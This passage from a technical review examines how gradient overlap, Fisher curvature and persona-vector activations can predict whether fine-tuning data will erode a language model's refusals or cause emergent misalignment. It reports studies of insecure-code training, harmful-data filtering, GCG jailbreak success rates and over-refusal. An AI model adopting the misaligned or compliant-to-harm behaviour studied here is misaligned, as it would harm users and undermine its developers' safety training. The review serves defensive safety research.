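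A model can become safer by refusing everything, so a good filter also has to avoid increasing over-refusal. On the OR-Bench prompts described earlier, refusals of harmless requests fell slightly for three models and rose slightly for Olmo, changing by less than 4 points in every case. Scores for math, coding and general knowledge also stayed close to those from training on the full dataset.

The ranking in this experiment was a forecast, since the gradients were computed before the training runs. It was harder than most forecasts because the gradients came from a different model, yet they still helped a model about 13 times larger from another family. Xia and colleagues had found that gradients from the small Pythia models were no better than random for choosing Llama 2's training data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety loss leaves a fairly general signal that different models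 share.

### When filtering stopped helping

Reddy and colleagues also varied how much data they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are again GCG success rates.

| Share removed | Gradient filter | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

Comparing the methods only at 20% understates the content judge's performance. The judge did best at 10%, with a rate of 35.0%, and up to that point the gap between the two methods was about the size of the statistical error. The gradient method did better beyond 10% because it continued to find damaging examples after the judge had run out of them.

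At 40%, the gradient filter's benefit had disappeared, which suggests that some examples with fairly high scores did not damage safety. Reddy and colleagues think both filters eventually start removing data that support safety.

The filter was probably already removing some of that data at 20%. It removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal of an illegal request. A refusal and an unsafe answer can share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients may be similar even though they teach opposite behavior.

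Subtracting the overlap with safe answers should correct for this, as it did for He and colleagues, but in this experiment it did worse than the simple overlap. The subtraction method also compared each example with one average harmful gradient, which may blur very different kinds of harm, while SafeTulu used many clusters. The tasks differ too, since finding 100 damaging examples doesn't require a good ranking of the next 188,000. Without a test that combines clusters and subtraction, it's hard to say which choice mattered.

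The gradient filter did respond to something that a reader of the data would miss. The content judge removed three sets of math problems at nearly the same rate, between 15.4% and 15.6%, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one set, 17.2% of another and 19.4% of the third. In the first set, the gradient filter was 1.71 times as likely to remove examples in which the model's program crashed and it had to try again. Simple, direct coding tasks also scored high, which might mean they strengthen a habit of immediate compliance. Reddy and colleagues present these patterns only as suggestions. They could test the first by removing only the examples with program errors and retraining.

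### Insecure code before and after training

In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link insecure code to the broad misbehavior that training on it can cause. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. They asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to coding and kept the answers that were clearly misaligned. They then scored each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the misaligned answers.

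The table shows the AUCs for ranking insecure examples above secure ones. The gradients came from either the starting model ("before") or the fine-tuned model ("after").

| Model supplying the gradients | Model supplying the misaligned answers | AUC after | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |

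The result of 0.865 for the fine-tuned Mistral model shows a strong link between two kinds of text that have little in common on the surface. In the starting models, the link was weak for Qwen and slightly reversed for Mistral, where secure code tended to score higher than insecure code.

Even these weak results relied on information that a real forecast would lack. The gradients came from the starting models, but the misaligned answers came from the fine-tuned models. Before training, a developer doesn't have those answers or know which questions will produce them. The developer could instead write examples of misalignment or take them from a different model that is already misaligned. The last two rows are closest to the second option, and the starting models' AUCs in those rows were 0.535 and 0.502.

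The choice of answers matters after training too. With gradients from the fine-tuned Qwen model, switching only the misaligned answers to Mistral's lowered the AUC to 0.247, so secure code outranked insecure code in about three quarters of pairs. Mistral's gradients, by contrast, worked almost as well with Qwen's answers as with Mistral's own.

The high AUCs after training might also reflect familiarity rather than misalignment. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which could itself affect the gradients. A model fine-tuned on the secure code would be a useful control. Retraining on a filtered version of the insecure code could also check whether the insecure examples with the highest scores cause the most misalignment, since the AUC shows only that the score separates the two datasets.

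A larger model doesn't clearly solve the problem. Among starting models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the contrast with SafeTulu to how directly the behaviors are linked in each case. Unsafe answers and ordinary helpful answers both involve complying with a request, whereas the link between insecure code and a wish to rule humanity is indirect and probably depends more on the particular model and its earlier training.

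### The same code with a different request

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) did find a clear pattern in the gradients of a model that hadn't yet been trained on insecure code. Training on insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the user in the examples asks for it for educational purposes. Giordani took 400 examples with such a request and 400 without, with identical code in the answers, and calculated their gradients on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct. The gradients covered only one set of weights in the last attention layer, about 26 million numbers per example.

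Giordani subtracted the average gradient of all 800 examples from each example's gradient, then compared every pair of gradients. Those from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani takes this as a sign that the model learns something from the intent behind a request as well as from the code, and that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training.

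The opposition is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the average produces it automatically. Suppose the average gradients of the two datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either dataset would move the model in almost the same direction. The overall average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. With two groups of equal size, this happens whenever their averages differ. Subtracting the average is a good way to find out whether the datasets differ, but it can't show that training on them would move the model in opposite directions.

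The experiment does establish that the starting model's gradients differ between the dangerous and harmless datasets, even when the answers are identical. This may be because the educational requests contain stock sentences about legitimate purposes. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could explain the result.

The clusters also can't be used to forecast which of two datasets leads to misalignment. They show only that the datasets differ, because Giordani didn't compare the gradients with those of misaligned answers. Reddy and colleagues made that comparison on the same starting model, with secure code in place of the educational requests, and got the AUC of 0.552. Giordani also did no new training runs and didn't rank examples by the harm they would do.

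### Rankings calculated after misalignment

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested a ranking much more thoroughly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned. But they calculated the ranking only from gradients taken at the end of this run, when the model was already misaligned, so the method is attribution.

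To build the target gradient, they collected ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and had another model score them for alignment. Answers that scored above the average for their question counted with the opposite sign from those that scored below it. Like subtracting the safe answers, this cancels what all the answers share, such as being in English and giving advice.

Paulo and colleagues then removed parts of the data and fine-tuned the original model 12 times on each reduced dataset. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate of misalignment. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. They also divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the top group gave a rate about 20 percentage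 points higher and the bottom group about 20 points lower, with a fairly steady trend in between.

Plain gradient cosine did almost as well as EK-FAC, which approximates the full influence function, including its inverse Hessian. This supports Reddy and colleagues' decision to leave out the inverse Hessian.

AUC can be misleading about how well a method reduces misalignment. In one comparison, the researchers mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and tried to identify the bad examples. WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, reached an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached 0.917. But removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did. The AUC measured how well each method recognized bad advice, which is a different task from estimating how much each bad example will change the model.

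The rankings also depended on the model. Across fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds, the rank correlation between influence scores was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering with another model's scores usually still helped, but less than filtering with the model's own.

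Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the target of the calculation. Similarity to one harmful answer can depend on incidental details. In one of their examples, a misaligned model's answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. The researchers therefore replaced the answer's loss with a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity points in an "evil" direction, found with a technique called persona vectors. The score becomes

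influence on the concept = g_v · H⁻¹ g_train

where g_v is the gradient of the activity in that direction while the model processes a misaligned answer. Training data about historical oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories then ranked highest.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. Each dataset contained equal parts normal and bad examples. They computed gradients on the fine-tuned models, using those models' own answers as targets. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, which confirmed the rankings. The concept-based score also separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did.

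Kowal and colleagues also tested simpler scores that use only the starting model's internal activity, without gradients. These can serve as forecasts because, unlike the gradient scores, they don't need the finished model. The fastest took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the gradient scores. The simpler scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions. They were much less reliable on the wrong math solutions, where the gradient scores did better.

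### Ranking examples and judging a dataset

Most of these experiments rank the examples within a dataset. A developer about to fine-tune a model first needs to know whether the dataset as a whole will cause harm, which can't be determined from a good ranking. Even a safe dataset has a top-scoring 20%. If every example's score rose by the same amount, the ranking and its AUC would not change.

Paulo and colleagues found that examples at the same position in an influence ranking can cause misalignment in one dataset but not in another. When they trained a model on the lowest-influence 20% of a dataset containing only bad advice, it still became misaligned. When half of the advice was good, the lowest 20% caused no misalignment, because those examples were nearly all good advice.

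SafeTulu has a similar gap. Reddy et al. report no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so their results show that the filtered data are safer than the full dataset, but not how much training on the full dataset reduced safety. He et al. did measure the starting model, and found that training on all of Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 34.6%. Their ranking could not have given that figure, because it also depends on the length of training and how the examples interact.

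As with forgetting, a score that is poor for individual examples could still work for averages, and so for judging datasets. In the insecure code experiment, if the scores for insecure and secure code follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.552 means that the average insecure example scores about 0.18 standard deviations above the average secure one. This gap is far too small to pick out individual examples, but with 6,000 examples in each group, it is about ten times its sampling error. A developer using the starting Qwen model could therefore be confident that the insecure dataset has the higher average overlap with those misaligned answers.

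With Mistral, the same reasoning gives the wrong answer, and the statistical evidence for that answer is even stronger. An AUC of 0.431 means the average insecure example scores about 0.25 standard deviations below the average secure one, a gap more than 13 times the sampling error. Adding more code examples would reduce the sampling error without correcting the answer. The errors must come from something that averaging over the training data can't remove, such as the choice of misaligned answers or the difference between the starting model and the trained one.

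The five mixtures that Yi and colleagues tested come closest to a direct test at the level of datasets, but they differ only in their share of openly harmful examples, which a content filter could estimate without gradients. A proper test would need many datasets that look harmless, only some of which cause harm. It would also have to compute gradients on the starting model and use examples of bad behavior that existed before training. Collections like those of Ye and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, which record outcomes for many datasets, would make such a test possible.

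## Why overlap changes during a training run

Gradient overlap depends on the model's parameters, which change during training. In the experiment with insecure code, for example, Reddy and colleagues got an AUC of 0.431 using gradients from the starting Mistral model and 0.865 using gradients from the fine-tuned model.

Two theories from 2026 differ on how well overlap measured on the starting model can predict side effects. In one, overlap at the start can force a model's outputs to change on other tasks, even if the parameters barely move. In the other, training can start with no overlap and then curve toward the parameters that safe behavior depends on.

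### Overlap that forces a change

Awasthi and colleagues work with the gradients of a model's outputs, not of its loss. For a model with a single output, the output gradient J(x) lists how much the output on input x would change if each parameter rose slightly. Their theory uses three quantities:

- The fine-tuning tangent space contains every direction that a forecaster can build by adding up multiples of the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples. The first step of gradient descent always lies in this space. If the model is linear in its parameters, so do all the later steps.
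- The population kernel, K, is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs on which the developer wants the model to stay the same. If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the average squared change in the outputs on those inputs is ΔᵀKΔ.
- The tangent-space overlap, γ, describes the direction in the tangent space that affects those outputs least. A move of length 1 in that direction causes an average squared change of γ², and a move of length 1 in any other direction in the space causes at least as much.

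For a linear model, the lower bound follows in three steps. Let r be the list of output changes that the fine-tuning data require, and let σ be the largest change in those outputs that a parameter change of length 1 can produce.

1. To fit the data, the parameters must move by at least |r|/σ.
2. Gradient descent keeps this movement inside the tangent space, so the average squared change in the other outputs is at least γ² times the squared distance moved.
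3. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half of that average squared change, which gives

spillover ≥ ½ (γ|r| / σ)²

Suppose a model multiplies its two parameters by the two entries of its input and adds the results. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), and its output must rise by 1, so gradient descent changes the parameters by (1, 0). The outputs for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which the developer wanted to keep the same, both rise by 0.6. The spillover is 0.18, which is the minimum in the formula. If every input were ten times as large, the parameters would need to move only a tenth as far, but both outputs would still rise by 0.6, so a small parameter change doesn't guarantee a small side effect.

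In a non-linear model, the output gradients change during training, so the parameters can leave the starting tangent space. The theorem covers such models if the required change r is small enough. Movement inside the space grows in proportion to r, while movement outside it grows at most in proportion to r². For a small edit, most of the movement is therefore inside the space, and the bound holds up to a constant factor.

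Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each model on two groups of inputs, then fine-tuned it on 32 relabeled examples from one group and measured the spillover to its outputs on the other. Each group's inputs lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the number of directions the two subspaces shared ranged from zero to six. In the attention model, average spillover rose from about 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. Penalizing movement away from the starting parameters substantially reduced that movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

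These experiments rule out distance between inputs as the explanation, because spillover grew when the second group's inputs were larger and so further from the fine-tuning examples. That growth could have occurred because doubling an input to a linear model also doubles the change in its output. The experiments don't rule out similarity in a looser sense, since groups that share more directions are more alike by most ordinary measures.

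### Where the bound stops helping

The theorem assumes a squared loss, while language models normally train on the log-probability of each token. It also assumes that the fine-tuning data contain far fewer outputs than the model has parameters. For a language model, every possible token at every position counts as an output. With a vocabulary of 32,000, 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each contain about 19 billion outputs, which exceeds the parameter count of many of the models in the earlier experiments.

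Even where the assumptions hold, the bound weakens as the data grow. Each new example can add directions to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction with the least effect on the other outputs. If even one direction leaves them unchanged, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if training moves the model in a different direction. A forecaster who can estimate the update would do better to calculate ΔᵀKΔ for it.

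The bound also counts improvements as spillover, so it can't show whether a side effect is harmful. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain emergent misalignment but acknowledge this needs testing on real language models.

### How long the starting gradients stay useful

A forecast from the starting model is most reliable when the model stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites work by Malladi and colleagues and by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, pointing out that some of Malladi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs were not linear.

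Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that a developer can keep training closer to linear by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters. Under a squared loss, their limit on how far the parameters can move is then proportional to

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where t is the training time, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Without the penalty, the limit is proportional to t. At t = 100, a penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces it from 100 to about 10. However, their limit on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty makes the model worse at the new task. Awasthi and colleagues used the same kind of penalty and still found spillover, so it may make a side effect easier to forecast without preventing it.

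How much overlap changes also depends on the type of training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hardly changed during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but changed much more during supervised fine-tuning. The starting kernel therefore stays accurate for longer in reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning offers less data to measure in advance.

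Even with the same data and starting model, the kernel can change differently depending on the learning rate. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained several kinds of small network to about the same loss at different learning rates. At higher rates, the final kernel's strongest directions matched the training targets more closely. A kernel measured before training doesn't depend on the learning rate chosen later, so it can't account for this difference.

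### A safety skill with no gradient

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is already optimal for a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests. Its probabilities exactly match those of the ideal answers, so no small change can improve them, and the gradient of the skill's loss is zero. The plain dot product with any fine-tuning gradient is then also zero, whether the new data contain poetry or instructions for violence, so it cannot measure the risk to the skill.

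The gradient is zero only when averaged over the ideal answers, because the gradients of individual answers cancel. A single harmful answer can still have a large gradient. If fine-tuning doubles its probability from 0.01% to 0.02%, its log-probability rises by 0.69, although the average loss on the safety skill hardly changes. This may be why He and colleagues could find damaging examples using gradients from a model that gave no fully harmful answers before fine-tuning.

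With no gradient to use, Springer and colleagues turn to curvature. For a small parameter change Δ, the rise in the skill's loss is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix, calculated on safety prompts. ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared change in the log-probabilities of the model's own answers. Elastic weight consolidation, described earlier, keeps only the diagonal of this matrix. Springer and colleagues use all of it to find the sensitive subspace, which contains the few directions in which F is largest. A small move in one of these directions does a lot of damage to the skill.

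In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a random update would have only about 0.000006% of its squared length in a sensitive subspace of 100 dimensions. Unrelated fine-tuning should then be almost harmless, yet it often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues explain this with their alignment instability condition, which has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of F's curvature lies in a small number of directions.
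2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient on the starting model is almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the parameters follow that gradient, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward the sensitive directions.

### A path that bends

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how overlap can change during training. Its fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, its refusal loss is 50y², and training starts at x = 0 and y = 0. The refusal loss is already at its minimum there, and only changes in y can raise it.

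At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training increases x and doesn't change y. The gradient of the refusal loss is (0, 0), so the dot product is zero. Adding the second-order term from the earlier section doesn't help, because the refusal loss stays at zero after a straight step of any length along x.

But as x grows above zero, increasing y starts to lower the loss through the term −xy. After training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The table gives the exact values for very small steps.

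| Training time | y | Refusal loss | Dot product of the two gradients | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.0201 | −0.40 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.329 | −3.33 | −0.36 |

Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the refusal loss about 16-fold, and doubling it again does the same. A developer who watched only the refusal loss would see almost no change at first and then a sharp rise.

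### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues derive this growth for models in general. If g_A is the fine-tuning gradient on the starting model and H_A is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, then the change in the parameters early in training is approximately

−t g_A + ½t² H_A g_A

The first term is a straight line, and the second is the bend. If g_A is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, only the bend moves the model along them. Substituting it into ½ΔᵀFΔ gives

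rise in the safety skill's loss ≈ (t⁴/8) (H_A g_A)ᵀ F (H_A g_A)

In the example, H_A g_A is (0, 1) and F is 100 for y, so the formula gives 12.5t⁴. That is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, very close to the values in the table. If g_A does overlap with the sensitive directions, the damage starts sooner and grows as t².

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that the damage is "structurally inevitable" under their three conditions, as they claim, because it allows an error proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (ten times as large at t = 0.1).

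Because of this gap in the proof, the three conditions can hold even when the refusal loss barely rises. If the refusal loss in the example were 50(y − x²/2)² instead of 50y², its value, gradient and curvature at the starting point would be the same, so all three conditions would still hold. But the loss at t = 0.2 would be about 0.000002 instead of 0.02, because the set of parameters that preserves refusals bends almost exactly as the path does. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues add a requirement that the coupling be strong compared with the rotation of the sensitive subspace. This would exclude the example, but their main result omits it, and the t³ error remains. The fourth-power law therefore describes one way that safety can fail after a reassuring start, but nobody has shown that this has to happen.

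The formula could also be used for a forecast that Springer and colleagues didn't test. They consider the curvature too computationally demanding to calculate, but the shortcut that Koh and Liang used can calculate H_A g_A without the full Hessian. A forecaster could then take the dot product of H_A g_A with the gradients of the model's own answers to safety prompts, square the results and average them. This would estimate the bend's effect on the starting model, at least for the early part of a run with plain gradient descent.

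### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues instead tested their Overlap Score. For each block of weights, they compress the change caused by fine-tuning into a vector v of 4,096 numbers and calculate vᵀFv, where F is a compressed Fisher matrix from the starting model. A high score means fine-tuning moved the weights a long way in directions that matter for safe answers.

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). In the table, "Alpaca, top 100" is the set of examples that He and colleagues selected with gradients from Llama 2 7B Chat.

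| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
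| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated the datasets well. The financial and medical advice scored about as high as the openly harmful answers, while the summaries, random Alpaca examples and math problems scored much lower. The exception was the top 100 Alpaca examples, which scored close to the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain this.

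This exception complicates the theory's case against first-order methods. He et al. had picked those 100 examples using an older method, plain gradient overlap, on a different starting model. Full fine-tuning on them did far more damage to Llama than full fine-tuning on 100 random examples (3.70 against 1.76), a danger that the Overlap Score missed.

Math training on Qwen may be another case that the score predicted wrongly. It raised the harmfulness rating to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues group it with the low-scoring datasets. The score may therefore distinguish types of data better than it predicts harm.

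With LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear link to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the starting model's Fisher matrix a worse guide.

The score is presented as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix. But the tested version also uses the finished model's weights, so it isn't a forecast. A developer who has those weights can test the model directly with harmful requests. Replacing the final weight change with the starting gradient would make the score a forecast, but if the theory is right, that version would miss the bend.

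The experiment also doesn't test whether the path curved into the sensitive directions during training, because a high score at the end could mean that it pointed there from the start. To tell these apart, Springer and colleagues would have needed to measure the overlap at the beginning or track the damage over time. They did check the first condition, low-rank sensitivity, by plotting the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. But they calculated the matrix from only 100 answers, so it could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues even if safety depended on millions of directions.

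*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt the second condition, initial orthogonality. Its candidate safety directions were the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning on either math or harmful answers put about the same share of the update into these directions as into random ones, but in both cases the part in these directions had more effect on behavior. When a dataset mixed math with harmful answers, removing these directions from the update made the model less harmful but also worse at math.

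Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general, not specifically for safety. They didn't use the Fisher matrix, so their results don't directly contradict Springer and colleagues. But if math and refusals depend on the same directions, a math gradient is unlikely to start out perpendicular to them. Damage could then begin with the first step, even if the training path never bends toward those directions. A high Overlap Score might also mean only that training had changed the model a lot.

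### Where both theories can hold

Awasthi and colleagues' theorem requires enough overlap at the start, and the size of edit it covers shrinks toward zero as that overlap does. Springer and colleagues' theory addresses the case where the initial overlap is almost zero.

Both effects can occur in one run. Suppose the fine-tuning loss in the example were −x − xy − 0.1y, so that training also pushes y up from the start. Then y is about 0.1t + t²/2. The direct push (0.1t) contributes more until t = 0.2, and the bend (t²/2) contributes more after that. A forecast from the starting model would be roughly right for a short run and much too low for a long one.

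A high overlap on the starting model therefore deserves more trust than a low one. If the overlap is high and the edit is small, Awasthi and colleagues' theorem implies that other outputs must change, provided its assumptions hold. A low overlap does not guarantee that other outputs will stay the same, because training can change direction later. Su and Zhang's failed forecasts of forgetting show that even very accurate local measurements can mislead once training moves the parameters far enough.

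Neither theory has explained the reversal in Mistral. A weak link that becomes strong during training fits the idea of a bending path, but Reddy and colleagues compared only the starting and finished models, so it isn't clear whether the change was gradual or sudden.

### Measuring again during the run

Recalculating both gradients at several points in a run would show whether the path is turning. In the two-parameter example, the dot product is already negative at t = 0.1, when the refusal loss is still less than half a percent of its value at t = 0.4. A second measurement at t = 0.2 shows that the dot product's magnitude has grown about eightfold. Another eightfold increase by t = 0.4 would bring the dot product to about −3.2, close to the true value of −3.33. Extending the refusal loss in a straight line from t = 0.1 would underestimate its value at t = 0.2 by a factor of three.

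Real gradients are much noisier than this, and the pattern may be less regular. The forecasts would also cover only the rest of the run, since training has already started. They could still be useful if they came early enough for the developer to stop training or change the data.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose parameters move equally far can lose very different amounts of general ability, so distance moved isn't an adequate substitute for measuring overlap. It also reports that, under fixed training conditions, runs follow nearly the same curve relating task loss to general performance, and that many methods for stabilizing training mainly change how fast the model moves along that curve. The paper proposes a warning signal, calculated during the run, that tracks whether curvature is pushing the updates toward directions associated with broad damage.

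Developers could also skip repeated gradient measurements and simply test the model at each checkpoint. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, regular behavior tests would often have let a developer stop training in time. An earlier warning from gradients would be more useful on their medical data, where early stopping failed, but nobody has yet shown that gradients can provide one.

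Checkpoints could also supply the examples of misbehavior that a developer lacks before training. A partly trained model might produce a few misaligned answers. The developer could use the gradients of those answers to find which of the remaining training examples would make the problem worse, and remove them before continuing.

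## Forecasts from activations and short trial runs

Some alternatives to gradient overlap use activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers as it reads or writes text. Recording activations only requires running the model, while computing a gradient also requires working backward through it. In the simplest alternative, the developer trains the model briefly and tests it, without recording activations or measuring gradient overlap.

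### Trait directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) treats a trait such as sycophancy or malice as a direction in activation space. The direction is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't.

The direction can then score training data before fine-tuning. For each example, the projection difference is

v · (a_data − a_own)

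where v is the trait direction, a_data is the activation on the answer in the dataset and a_own is the activation on the starting model's own answer to the same prompt. Averaging over the examples gives a score for the dataset. If a training answer measures 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 0.5, the difference is 2.5. If the model is already sycophantic and its own answer measures 2.8, the difference is only 0.2, because the example has little left to teach.

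*Persona Vectors* uses this score to identify data that will give a model the trait. In the experiments described earlier, Kowal and colleagues compared gradient scores with simpler scores, including this one, which took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The fastest of the simpler scores leaves out the model's own answers, so it can give a high score to data that resemble what the model already writes.

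A developer may not need a new trait direction for every version of a model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), trait directions formed early in pretraining, and adding those early directions to the finished chat model's activations still changed its behavior. But that experiment tested control over a trait and did not forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

### From a gradient to a direction

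Kowal and colleagues show how projection difference relates to gradient overlap. They start with the dot product of two gradients: that of the trait's strength on a test prompt, and that of the loss on a training example. This equals

v · M g

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations at one layer. M is a kernel that describes how training on one prompt moves the activations on another. They then replace M with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that training on any prompt moves the activations on every other prompt in the same way. Finally, they replace g with the gap between the two answers' activations. They argue that a large gradient should accompany a large gap, but this is a rough correspondence and not a proof.

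Projection difference therefore doesn't depend on the test prompt. It can indicate that a dataset pushes a model toward malice, but not whether the malice will stay within coding questions or spread to conversations about marriage.

A related theory concerns feature superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues use a gradient-step derivation to explain why strengthening one feature also strengthens features close to it. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of training data with a harmful direction confirmed that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers in that direction.

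A single layer is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and training strengthens feature f₁ in the output. One gradient step adds η f₁hᵀ to W. On another prompt, with input h′, the strength of a second feature f₂ then changes by

η (f₁ · f₂)(h · h′)

If η is 0.1, the features have a dot product of 0.3, and the inputs have a dot product of 0.5, then the second feature rises by 0.015. Projection difference includes the similarity between features but leaves out the similarity between inputs. Input similarity probably matters, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that rewriting the training data in a different format cut misalignment by about half.

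### Measuring both in one model

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined activations and gradients in the same starting model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

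For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the starting model caused as many as 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

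This is strong evidence that the starting model already contains a structure that can produce broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence that this structure explains why misalignment spreads from narrow data, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left misalignment almost unchanged (26.6% instead of 26.7%), presumably because training could reach the same activations through other changes to the weights.

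Nadaf also tested a true gradient forecast. For each of 75 prompts, the target was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. Nadaf took the gradient of this margin on the starting model and multiplied it by the first step that Adam would take on the training data.

For 69% of the prompts, the first step on insecure code pushed the margin further toward misalignment than the first step on the same code with an educational request. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared. Ordinary chat data had a higher cosine with the misalignment margin (0.023) than insecure code did (0.019), so ranking datasets by plain overlap would have rated harmless chat as more dangerous than insecure code.

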